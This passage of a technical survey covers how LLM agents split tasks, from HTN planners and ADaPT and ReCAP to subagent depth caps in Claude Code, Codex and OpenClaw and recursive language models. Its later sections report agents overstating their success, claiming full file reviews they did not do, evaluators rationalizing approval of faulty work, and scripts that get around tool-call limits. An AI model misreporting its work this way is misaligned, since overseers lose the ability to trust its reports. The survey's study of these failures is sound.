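Some planners set a maximum depth, but only for one round of search. They use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. A formula has a finite length, so it can't describe trees of every possible depth. In *totSAT*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo therefore choose a maximum depth *K* and translate the planning problem into a formula for that depth. According to *Block Compression and Invariant Pruning for SAT-based Totally-Ordered HTN*, the formula has to represent every possible tree up to depth *K*. If the solver finds that no combination works, the planner raises *K* and tries again.

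For the eight parcels, such a planner would succeed at *K* = 1 with the fixed library, at *K* = 4 with the halving library and at *K* = 8 with the one-at-a-time library. Failure at *K* = 7 would show only that no plan has a depth of 7 or less. If a programmer capped *K* at 2, the planner would fail with both recursive libraries, although the courier can deliver the parcels.

The depth at which the planner can safely give up depends on the problem. For a library without cycles, it can stop at the library's maximum depth. Totally ordered problems without variables also have a limit, even with recursion. If the same task occurs twice on a branch with the same starting and final states, the planner can replace the upper occurrence with the lower one, which makes the tree shallower. No plan therefore needs a depth greater than the number of entries in the table described above, but that limit,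 21 million, is too high to help much in practice. For HTN problems in general, no program can calculate a sufficient limit, because that would make plan existence decidable, which it is not.

### Language models that supply missing methods

The main practical difficulty with HTN planning is that someone has to write the methods by hand. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, recount that the organisers of a planning competition in 2000 disqualified SHOP because flaws in its hand-written knowledge led to plans that didn't solve the problems. Recent systems use a language model to fill gaps in the methods.

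ChatHTN, the planner by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, follows the same loop as SHOP but does something different when no method applies to a compound task. It sends ChatGPT the task's preconditions and intended effects, the current facts and the available actions. A second prompt asks ChatGPT to turn its answer into a list of primitive tasks. The planner puts these in place of the compound task and continues as usual. (The trigger is a missing method, whereas as-needed decomposition starts from a failed attempt to do the task.)

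ChatGPT's answer may be wrong, so ChatHTN adds a verifier task after the subtasks. The verifier is an action that changes nothing, and its preconditions are the compound task's intended effects. If the parcel hasn't reached the airport, the verifier can't run and the planner rejects the answer. Any plan that ChatHTN returns is correct, provided the facts and actions describe the world correctly. However, ChatHTN may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

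Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on parcel transport, a household robot, and search and rescue, removing either one method or all the methods for one task. ChatHTN found a plan within five attempts in every case, and it took four attempts when it had no methods for the top-level transport task. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models, so these failure counts are out of date.

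The answers have this shape because of ChatHTN's design, not ChatGPT's ability. ChatGPT is allowed to return only primitive tasks, so its answer always adds exactly one level below the task it decomposes. If the method for delivering parcels were missing, ChatGPT would have to list eight deliveries, just like the fixed library. The depth of ChatHTN's tree therefore depends partly on which methods a human happened to leave out.

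*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN so that it learns from the chatbot's answers. When an answer passes the verifier, the system replaces particular names with variables, so a procedure for rescuing Maria becomes one for rescuing any survivor. It then works backwards from the intended effects, through the actions, to find which facts must hold at the start. These facts become the preconditions of a new method. Reusing the method saves time because applying it takes a few hundred nanoseconds, while querying the chatbot takes several seconds.

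The tests again used GPT-4 Turbo, with ten random problems in each of two domains. The learning version made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems as the other version. Both versions often failed when the top-level method was missing. ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan at once, and successful plans in the transport domain had about 50 to 80 actions.

The system also can't learn a recursive method. In the search-and-rescue domain, a hand-written method rescues one survivor and then repeats the check for survivors, so it works for any number. If the system learns from a place with two survivors, it gets a method for rescuing exactly two and has to query ChatGPT again when it finds three. Xu and Muñoz-Avila suggest looking for repeated patterns in the answers, such as "load, drive, unload", or letting ChatGPT return compound tasks as well as primitive ones.

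If ChatGPT were allowed to return compound tasks, its answer could include the task it was asked to split. This would allow recursive methods, and therefore trees of any depth, but it would also make endless splitting more likely. ChatHTN sometimes looped even when ChatGPT returned only primitive tasks, so Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made the planner record every combination of state and task it encounters and abandon a branch if a combination recurs.

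## Splitting a task only when a direct attempt fails

In HTN planning, whoever writes the library decides in advance which tasks are primitive. With as-needed decomposition, the agent instead tries the whole task first and splits it only if the attempt fails, so a task counts as primitive if the attempt succeeds.

*ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) presents a system, ADaPT, that splits a task only when a direct attempt fails. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) credits it with introducing recursive splitting after a failed attempt. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, which is many generations behind current models, so the scores are out of date. The system's loop is still useful because it shows what makes the tree of subtasks deep or shallow.

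### The ADaPT loop

ADaPT consists of two language-model components and an ordinary program, the controller, which decides when to call them. The executor acts in the environment and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The planner only writes plans. For every task, the controller does the following:

1. If the task is deeper than a preset maximum, return failure.
2. Give the task to the executor, which works until it reports "task completed" or "task failed", or until it has used up its 15 or 20 turns.
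3. If the executor reports success, return success.
4. Otherwise, ask the planner for a short plan, usually of three to five steps, linked with AND or OR.
5. Run this same procedure on the steps, one level deeper. An AND plan succeeds if every step succeeds. An OR plan succeeds as soon as one step does.

In one of the paper's examples, a household robot in a text game has to put a clean mug on a desk. If the executor fails because it can't find a mug, the planner writes "find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk". The executor tries the first of these steps alone, and if it fails again, the planner splits that step into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer. The executor can clean the mug and put it down without splitting those steps, so they stay at depth 1, while the search goes to depth 2.

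The plans are short because the planner has no information about where the mug is. A ten-step plan would require guesses, and one wrong guess could make the later steps fail.

An HTN planner such as SHOP finds dead ends before acting, so it can back out of them without consequences. ADaPT's executor fails while acting in the environment, and may have changed things by then. This hardly matters if a mug ends up in the wrong cupboard. But if the web shop's agent sends a garbled email to every customer and then reports failure, splitting the task into smaller steps won't undo the damage. As-needed decomposition is best suited to tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and can be reversed.

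### What ADaPT achieved with GPT-3.5

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT in the household game ALFWorld and two other environments, WebShop and TextCraft. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a customer's description from a simulated site with 1.18 million products. In TextCraft, which the researchers created, the agent has to make items out of other items using recipes from the game Minecraft.

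| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Detailed plan first, no further splitting | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Executor alone, several tries | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion (retries the whole task with notes on what went wrong) | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Splitting the task once at the start made no difference on ALFWorld and hurt performance on WebShop, so planning alone doesn't explain the gain. More computation alone doesn't explain it either, because the two methods that retry made a similar number of calls to the language model. Each figure is from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

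Prasad and colleagues chose a maximum depth of 2 in ALFWorld and WebShop and 3 in TextCraft. (They start counting at 1, so they give these limits as 3 and 4.) In their tests on development data, success in all three environments was still rising at a maximum depth of 2, the highest they tried in those tests.

TextCraft also shows how much of the allowed depth ADaPT used. Each item's recipe has a depth. A beehive, for instance, requires planks, which the player must make first.

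| Recipe depth | Success, executor alone | Success, ADaPT | Average depth ADaPT used when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 78.2% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 38.7% | 1.8 |

By the paper's count, ADaPT's task trees had an average depth of 1.9 for the simpler recipes and 2.8 for the more complex ones, although it could have gone to depth 3 for either. The trees were about one level shallower than the recipes because the executor could often handle the last part of a recipe without help.

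### A better model can flatten the tree

In one TextCraft run, the executor had to fetch diorite, a kind of stone. There was none to pick up, so it crafted the diorite from other materials without calling the planner. Fetching diorite was therefore a primitive task for this executor, but it would have been a compound task for a weaker one, which would have made the task tree deeper.

The rule can be written down. Let *D*(*t*) be the depth of the tree for task *t*. Then

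*D*(*t*) = 0 if the executor completes *t* directly, and otherwise

*D*(*t*) = 1 + the largest *D*(*u*) among the steps *u* of the plan for *t*.

If a new executor can do everything the old one could and more, and the planner still writes the same plans, every branch ends where it did before or higher up. The tree can therefore become shallower but never deeper. Its depth depends on the executor as well as on how the task is described, whereas with HTN libraries it depended only on the description.

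Prasad and colleagues also tested this dependence by weakening the executor. They kept GPT-3.5 but gave it only demonstrations of single skills, such as picking up or heating an object. On its own, this executor completed 3.3% of the ALFWorld development games. Within ADaPT, which split the tasks it failed, it completed 41.7%.

Newer models need less splitting. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports results on TextCraft without ADaPT's planner. GPT-4o completed 87.8% of the recipes of depth 2 and 64% of those of depth 3, while OpenAI's o3 completed 100% and 84%. GPT-3.5 alone had completed 26.9% and 1.8%. The prompts and the selection of recipes differ between the papers, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. With o3 as the executor, ADaPT would leave most of these recipes as a single task at depth 0. It would still need to split the hardest recipes, those of depth 4, because o3 failed at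 all of them.

With as-needed decomposition, the depth of the tree can change when only the model changes. Suppose the agent that moves the web shop to a new payment provider works this way, and its current model produces the tree of depth 4 described earlier. The company then switches to a better model, which still can't do the whole move in one attempt but can do each of its three subtasks directly, including rebuilding the checkout. The tree now has a depth of 1. The new model still has to decide what to do about the troublesome currency, but it does so while working on the checkout, so the decision no longer appears as a task in the tree. An auditor who used to review everything at depth 3 would find nothing there, although the job, the tools and the controller are the same.

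Task trees tend to get shallower as models improve, but not always. A new model usually replaces the planner as well as the executor, and its plans may be more detailed. People also give better models bigger tasks, which can make the trees deep again.

Developers sometimes remove a level by hand for the same reason. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code and an evaluator tested it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the generator worked in "sprints" of one feature at a time, and the specification for a game-making tool spanned ten sprints. After the release of Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. The two versions built different applications, so this was not a controlled comparison.

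The planner and the evaluator stayed. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and built an application with fewer features. Some levels therefore do more than make up for a weak executor, and a better model doesn't necessarily make them redundant. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. A count of an agent's levels can become outdated in the same way.

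### ReCAP: a deep task tree with one agent

ADaPT starts the executor afresh for each step and passes on very little. In the household game, the new run receives only the last successful action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RECAP* that this scatters information across the levels, so an agent can keep repeating the same mistake. Their system, ReCAP, does all its task splitting in one running context.

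In ReCAP, the model first writes a complete list of subtasks, but works only on the first. If the environment accepts that subtask as an action, the model carries it out; otherwise, the model splits it into another list and handles that list the same way. Whenever a subtask ends, the controlling program puts the rest of the parent task's list back into the context, and the model revises the list in light of what has happened. ReCAP therefore splits tasks without waiting for an attempt to fail, although a failure can lead it to change the plan.

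The context holds only the most recent messages, typically 64 rounds, so the original plan would drop out during a long job if the list were not put back. The program needs to store only the plans on the path from the root to the current task, so storage grows with the depth of the tree, not the total number of tasks.

One case from the cooking game Robotouille shows the benefit. The agent had to cut an onion, but there was a lettuce on the cutting board. ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single sequence, kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off again. ReCAP returned to the parent task, added a step to move the lettuce to an empty table, and continued.

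Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task. They used GPT-4o for all the tests below except the last, which used GPT-4.1.

| Test | ReAct | ADaPT | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotouille, actions finish at once | 38% | 40% | 70% |
| Robotouille, some actions take time | 24% | 14% | 53% |
| ALFWorld | 84% | not tested with GPT-4o | 91% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 63.5% | not tested | 63.5% |
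| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 39.6% | not tested | 44.8% |

ReCAP's advantage is largest on the cooking tasks, which take between 10 and 82 steps. It has no advantage on FEVER, which takes at most ten. Running ReCAP on the 134 ALFWorld games cost $118, compared with $38 for ReAct.

For one recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, Zhang and colleagues measured an average tree depth of 3.4 over 20 runs. They don't say whether the root counts as depth 0 or 1, so the figure may be 2.4 in the convention used here. ReCAP's agent tree has depth 0 in either case, so a limit on nested subagents would not affect it.

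Limiting the depth of the task tree sharply reduced ReCAP's success rate on the same recipe, from 80% without a limit to 70% with at most five levels, 60% with four, 10% with three and 0% with two. This is evidence against three levels as a design rule, but only for a system like ReCAP, in which the lowest level must consist of single actions. With too few levels, the model has to turn a vague task directly into an exact movement. ADaPT's executor can take up to 20 turns on one task, so it can do more with the same number of levels. The result also comes from a single recipe and an old model.

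### When the executor misjudges its own success

In ADaPT, when the executor reports "task completed", the controller treats the work as done and does not split the task. If the executor wrongly reports failure, the controller wastes some effort and the tree becomes deeper than necessary. If it wrongly reports success, the branch ends with the work undone. A shallow tree may therefore mean that the executor is very capable or that it is overconfident, and there is no way to tell which from the tree alone.

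Prasad and colleagues compared the executor's assessments of its own success with the environments' scoring. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, the executor overestimated its success only slightly, because the agent either has the item or doesn't. In WebShop, where a product may partly fit a description, the executor overestimated its success rate by more than 30 points. As a result, ADaPT stopped splitting tasks too early.

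False reports of success compound in AND plans. If an executor completes 70% of its steps but always reports success, a plan with four independent steps will always appear finished, even though all four steps succeed only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). In an OR plan, one false report can keep the controller from trying an option that would have worked.

ReCAP relies less on the model's judgment about when to stop splitting, because in the cooking game the environment determines which actions are valid, and splitting ends there. But the model still decides whether a parent task is complete, which it signals by returning an empty list of subtasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing outside the model checks this decision.

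More capable models have not removed the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent, built on the same model, read each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. These estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61% respectively, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

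Asking the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. Under ordinary review, it gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, it did so for only 45%, so a controller that split every task rated below 70% would have caught more of the failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, which would make a controller split more tasks without making it better at choosing which ones to split.

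Agents also misreport how much they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Agents required to use subagents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. A controller that accepted such reports as proof of completion would close many branches too early.

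### Other ways to decide when to stop

One remedy is to have a separate evaluator judge the executor's work. In Anthropic's application builder, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each sprint, with 27 criteria for one sprint, and the evaluator then clicked through the running program to check. Separating the roles wasn't enough, because early versions of the evaluator found real faults and then rationalized approving the work. The engineer adjusted the evaluator over several rounds before finding its grading reasonable, but this was easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

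Ordinary code can do some of the checking. The system in *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) decides what to do next partly by testing whether a subtask's output has the required format, and repeats only the subtask that failed. A format check is reliable, but it can't catch a wrong answer that has the right format.

Other systems split a task without checking whether the executor can already do it. The prompts in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instruct an agent to stop splitting once a subtask is a single tool call, and describe the maximum depth as "a BUDGET, not a quota". A better executor doesn't make the tree shallower under this rule, because what counts as primitive depends on the tools. A capable model therefore has to work through many small tasks that it could have handled as one.

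*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes furthest in this direction by giving every step its own call to a language model. Even if each step were right 99.999% of the time, a million in a row would all be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. The system therefore corrects errors after each step and discards answers whose form suggests a mistake. Its task tree has a depth of only 1, because the million steps follow one another directly below the root.

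Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, look for a stopping signal in the reasoning process itself. They object that a fixed number of steps is too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones, and that models misjudge their confidence most on the hardest problems. They distinguish two operations on what a system currently holds, *θ*: adding a new piece of evidence *e*, written *P*ₑ, and tidying up without new evidence, written *Q*. Their "order-gap" is the distance between the results of doing these in either order:

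Ω(*θ*; *e*) = ‖*Q*(*P*ₑ(*θ*)) − *P*ₑ(*Q*(*θ*))‖.

If the gap stays small over several steps, the system stops, because more evidence probably won't change the answer. So far Guha and colleagues have illustrated this only with a small worked example, and they note that a small gap doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In WebShop, the gap could also stay small for an agent that had settled on the wrong product.

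## Agents that start further agents, and the limits set on their depth

ReCAP works through a deep task tree with a single agent. Many current products instead let an agent hand a subtask to a subagent, which may start subagents of its own. The agents then form a growing tree too, and most developers limit its depth.

### How an agent starts a subagent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. Suppose the agent that moves the web shop to a new payment provider runs in Claude Code and wants a subagent to rebuild the checkout. Going by Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 and an earlier version from July, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, this takes five steps:

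1. The lead agent writes a message that describes the task.
2. Claude Code gives the subagent a fresh context window. It contains the message, a system prompt for this kind of subagent, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It leaves out the lead agent's conversation with the user and the files that the lead agent has read.
3. The subagent gets the lead agent's tools, apart from a few such as the one for asking the user questions, unless its definition restricts them further. It also inherits the lead agent's permissions. If the user has turned off permission prompts for the lead agent, the subagent can act without prompts too.
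4. The subagent works, usually in the background, while the lead agent gets on with something else. If an action needs permission, the request goes to the user.
5. The subagent returns a final report. Claude Code flags any text in it that imitates system messages, and labels the report as the subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user.

The lead agent receives no record of the searches, failed attempts and rejected options behind the report. Claude Code keeps the full transcript for 30 days by default, so a person can still read it.

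Information can get lost in both directions. Even if the user has told the lead agent how many customers pay in the troublesome currency, the subagent knows this only if the lead agent put it in the message or somebody wrote it in the project's instruction files. The lead agent learns that the subagent dropped the currency only if the subagent mentions it in its report.

Developers accept this loss because a long job would otherwise fill the main agent's context with logs and search results. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to delegation in the coding agent Codex, recommends that subagents return summaries so that the main agent can focus on requirements and decisions. Claude Code also offers a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork's context would include the information about the customers, so what a subagent lacks depends on how its parent starts it, not only on its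 depth.

Subagents usually inherit their parent agent's powers to act more completely than its knowledge. In Codex, a subagent inherits the permissions the user chose during the session, even if its own configuration file has different defaults. In OpenAI's Agents API, subagents share the main agent's files and inherit its credentials for outside tools.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

A harness is the software that turns a language model into a working agent, including its tools, file access and the program that runs it. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) study a system in which every subagent has a complete harness. In recursive language models, by contrast, a model passes pieces of its input to further model calls that have no tools.

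Each subagent in this system can read, write and search files, run commands and search the web. It makes a plan before it acts, and it can start subagents as its parent can, down to a default depth of 3.

For one to five items, the parent starts a subagent for each with a separate tool call. For more, it writes a Python script that creates a subagent for every item or group of items and runs them in parallel. Each subagent receives its item, relevant excerpts and instructions for formatting its answer. It works in its own workspace, without access to its parent's context, and has no shared memory or communication channel with its siblings. It saves its answer as a structured record. The script combines these records, and the parent receives only the script's printed output.

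The script also gets around model providers' limits on how many tool calls a model can make in one turn, because a single call can run it and start thousands of agents.

Lumer and colleagues tested the system on Oolong, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from throughout a long text. One document has 1,772 entries across 536,000 tokens. A single coding agent can't process all of these at once, so it tends to write a search pattern and apply it to every entry. This approach fails when an entry's meaning isn't obvious from its wording. With subagents, a model can read each entry.

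| System | Model | Oolong score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document given to the model | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| Single coding agent (Codex) | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Recursive Agent Harness | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Recursive Agent Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

The test had 199 questions on texts from 1,000 to 4 million tokens long. With GPT-5, the gain over the single coding agent was 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14.8. The interval is somewhat too narrow because Lumer and colleagues took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper and treated them as exact.

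Lumer and colleagues attribute the gain to the harness, since the model was the same. That is reasonable, but the harnesses differ in several ways. For example, many agents can do more work than one. They did not measure the tokens or time that the GPT-5 runs used, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using more of either.

With GPT-5, the system scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but only 53% to 80% on longer texts, with about 15 questions per length. Questions with numeric answers were among the hardest, at 69%. A numeric answer that is off by *e* earns 0.75^*e* points, so a count that misses by two earns 0.56. Lumer and colleagues also attribute some of the losses to runs, mostly on long texts, in which the parent answered without starting any subagents. Elsewhere they write that every run produced a script for starting subagents, so their account of this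 failure is inconsistent.

The scores compare whole systems rather than different depths, and one level of delegation is enough to have a separate subagent read each entry. The results are therefore weak evidence that the second and third levels the cap allows are useful.

### Depth caps as budgets

The table shows the default depth caps in several current systems, with the main agent at depth 0. (This assumes that Lumer and colleagues count the same way as the others.)

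| System | Default depth cap | Can the user change it? | Documentation from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Recursive Agent Harnesses | 3 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Claude Code | 3 | Yes | November 2026 |
| OpenClaw | 5 | Yes, from 1 to 5 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI's Responses API, multi-agent mode | None | No cap to change | November 2026 |

The makers justify their caps as a way to limit resource use and keep control. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep the cap at 1 unless they specifically need recursive delegation. With a higher cap, a broad instruction to delegate can lead each new agent to start several more, which uses more tokens, time and local computing power and makes runs harder to predict. Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents in June and said it set a cap of 5 "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". Lumer and colleagues also want to prevent unbounded growth.

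A little arithmetic shows why depth matters so much for cost. If every agent has *b* subagents and the cap is *d*, the tree can contain

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

subagents. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps, each agent can have five active subagents by default, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. That allows 5 subagents at a cap of 1, 155 at a cap of 3 and 3,905 at the default cap of 5.

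A depth cap still limits the total number of agents only crudely, because a script can start thousands of subagents at depth 1. Developers therefore add other limits. Claude Code allows 20 running subagents by default, and Codex allows six open agent threads. OpenAI's Responses API, which lets developers build their own agents, uses only this kind of limit. By default, it allows three active subagents at once across the whole tree.

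The caps are unlikely to be estimates of how many levels of delegation a job naturally has, because Claude Code's cap changed twice in about six weeks, too quickly to reflect changes in programming work. In June 2026 the cap was 5, and users couldn't change it. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) lowered the default to 1. *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) listed this as a breaking change because anyone with nested subagents now had to adjust a setting. On 24 July the default became 3. Anthropic also added a limit of 200 subagents per session on 17 July, to stop runaway delegation, and removed it on 7 August.

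Claude Code's behavior at the depth limit supports the same conclusion. It withholds the tool for starting agents from an ordinary subagent at the limit, so that subagent does all of its work itself, however many more times it has to split the task.

OpenAI presumably wouldn't have set Codex's default depth limit to 1 if most users needed more, so one level of delegation is probably enough for most of their jobs. But this is a judgement about whether further levels are worth their cost with today's models and prices. The two caps of 3 don't support three tiers either, because a main agent with three levels of subagents is four levels of agents.

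OpenClaw comes closer to a three-part scheme, with three roles: main agent, orchestrator and leaf. Orchestrators can start subagents and leaves can't. By default, though, orchestrators occupy depths 1 to 4. If the user lowers the cap to 2, an orchestrator at depth 2 becomes a leaf, even in the middle of its job. A subagent's role depends on its distance from the cap, not on the kind of decisions it makes.

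### Declaring what to hand off and what to keep

A depth cap doesn't stop an agent from passing on its whole task. Under a cap of 3, the main agent can give a job to a subagent, which gives it to another, and so on until the agent at depth 3 has to do it. The three agents above it have only reworded the task. This is a real problem, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced a change to make Claude Code's agents less likely to do it.

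Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe a rule that limits when a subagent can start another. LCM stands for Lossless Context Management, a memory system they built into a coding agent named Volt. To start another agent, a subagent must declare which work it is handing off and which work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work to keep, the program that runs the agents rejects the request with an instruction to do the job directly.

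In the web shop, the subagent that rebuilds the checkout could hand off the currency question but not the entire checkout. The rule stops some trees that are only two levels deep, which a depth cap of 3 would allow. It also allows some trees that the cap would stop, such as a chain of ten agents that each do a real part of the job.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the rule guarantees that delegation will end without a depth limit, because each handover makes the task smaller. Erol and colleagues ruled out unlimited nesting in HTN planning in a similar way, by numbering tasks. Counting down from a whole number must eventually reach zero, but the declaration in LCM is text written by a language model. An agent could keep "checking the result" for itself and hand on everything else, and the next agent could do the same. Even honest declarations guarantee an end only if the work has a smallest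 unit, since agents could otherwise keep handing off half of what is left.

The rule doesn't apply to the main agent or to read-only agents that can't start others. It also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work among parallel siblings, because siblings don't form a chain. However, each sibling can split its own share the same way, which makes the tree deeper. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this has not led to runaway delegation in their use, probably because each level works on smaller units. They saw none in their evaluation either, but it used Oolong, whose questions mostly break down into many similar items, so it was not a demanding test of long chains.

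The guard is therefore better at preventing one kind of waste than at guaranteeing termination. A developer could combine it with a cap, which works even when an agent's declarations are wrong.

### Whether a tool call counts as a level

Codex has a default depth cap of 1, which allows two levels, a main agent and its subagents. Tool calls, if counted, add a third level, so the main agent decides what to achieve, a subagent works out the steps and a tool carries them out. Someone who expects strategic, tactical and operational tiers could easily see them here.

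Both counts are correct, but they apply to different trees. An ordinary tool call is a primitive task, so it adds a level to the task tree but not to the agent tree. The main agent can also call tools itself, and those branches have only two levels, so the three levels are not a fixed sequence.

Some tool calls are harder to classify because they contain model calls or whole agents. LCM has two such tools. LLM-Map asks a model the same question once for each item in a list. Agentic-Map starts a full agent for each item, and these agents can call Agentic-Map themselves.

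| A single tool call that… | Levels it adds to the agent tree |
|---|---|
| edits a file | None |
| runs LLM-Map on a list | None, unless a single model call counts as an agent |
| runs Agentic-Map on a list | One or more |
| runs a script that starts subagents | One or more |

In the last two rows, the caller makes one tool call, and someone who treats every tool call as the end of a branch would miss all the agents below it. It is safer to count an agent wherever it starts, including inside a tool. Whether LLM-Map's model calls count as agents depends on the definition. They have no tools and pursue no goal over several steps, so they aren't agents in the sense used here. In a recursive language model, however, the recursion consists of calls like these, and its depth is measured in model calls.

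What a limit covers also depends on how the product counts agents. Claude Code's limit of 20 running subagents blocks only those that Claude starts with the standard subagent tool. Its workflows, in which a script starts the agents, have separate limits. Anthropic describes workflows as coordinating tens to hundreds of agents. No single one of these limits therefore determines how large Claude Code's agent tree can get.

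### Agents that message one another

In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from the subagents it started, and combines them before reporting to its own parent. Recursive Agent Harnesses also isolates sibling agents from one another. In both, the agent tree is a good guide to what each agent could have known.

Other products let agents contact agents they did not start. In the Responses API, agents can look up the current tree and send messages to the agents in it. A new subagent in Claude Code may receive a list of the other named agents in the session, and it can message them if it has the messaging tool. Since August 2026, separate Claude Code sessions that share no main agent have also been able to message one another, even on different machines.

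The agents still form a tree, because every subagent has exactly one parent, but their messages form a network. A main agent with 20 direct subagents has 20 links to them, but these 21 agents make 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs that might exchange messages. Depth is a poor guide to how information moves through the network, since an agent at depth 3 can write directly to one at depth 1 in another branch.

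Subagents can help each other by sharing what they find. Suppose the web shop's lead agent starts a second subagent to email the customers, and this subagent notices how many of them pay in the troublesome currency. If it tells the subagent working on the checkout, the shop may keep the currency. An auditor could not explain that decision from the agent tree alone, because the decisive fact came from a sibling. The auditor would need the messages between the subagents, which are not always easy to get. In OpenAI's Agents API, the live record of a session can omit messages between agents, though developers can look up each subagent's saved history afterwards.

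The agent that another agent reports to can change during a job. In Claude Code, a subagent can wake an agent that has already finished by sending it a message. In an interactive session, the woken agent reports to the subagent that woke it, even if that subagent is not its parent. Under the rules documented in July, a background subagent woken from higher up the tree kept the same depth under the cap.

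Anthropic sets a stricter hierarchy for authority than for communication. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as directions for its task, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval for an action that needs permission.

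## Does deeper recursion help?

If two or three levels were enough for every job, a developer would lose little by allowing only that many. ADaPT's success rate was still rising at the greatest depth tested, but those tests used GPT-3.5 and measured depth in the task tree. In later tests of nested model calls and nested agents, extra levels sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

### How a recursive language model works

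Language models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it fits in the context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) work around this by keeping the input outside the window, where the model can examine it with code.

One of their test problems has a log of 787 trivia questions, each marked with the ID of a user. The task is to list every pair of users who both have at least one question of certain kinds, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The log doesn't state what kind each question is, so a keyword search is unreliable. A recursive language model handles the problem roughly as follows:

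1. The controlling program stores the log as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the log is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code that prints a few lines, to find out the format.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the log into batches and sends each batch to a further model call, which sorts the questions by kind.
4. The session keeps the answers in variables, and the model sees only a shortened printout.
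5. Ordinary code builds the list of pairs, and the model returns the variable that contains it.

In one run, 131 users qualified, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. A model that returns a variable doesn't have to write these out one by one. Qwen3-Coder had the list ready in this run, but it rebuilt the list several times and then wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

By default, the sub-calls are plain model calls without a Python session, so the depth is 1. At greater depths, a sub-call can have its own session and make further sub-calls. At depth 0, the model has the session but can't make any sub-calls.

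### Depths 0 to 3 with two models

Zhang and colleagues first used a recursion depth of 1 and left deeper recursion for future work. A later version of their paper compares depths from 0 to 3. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls in the GPT-5 runs. Both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder are well behind current models. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
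|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | GPT-5 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 46 | 44.7 | 68 | 68.7 |
| Oolong | GPT-5 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs of users | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |

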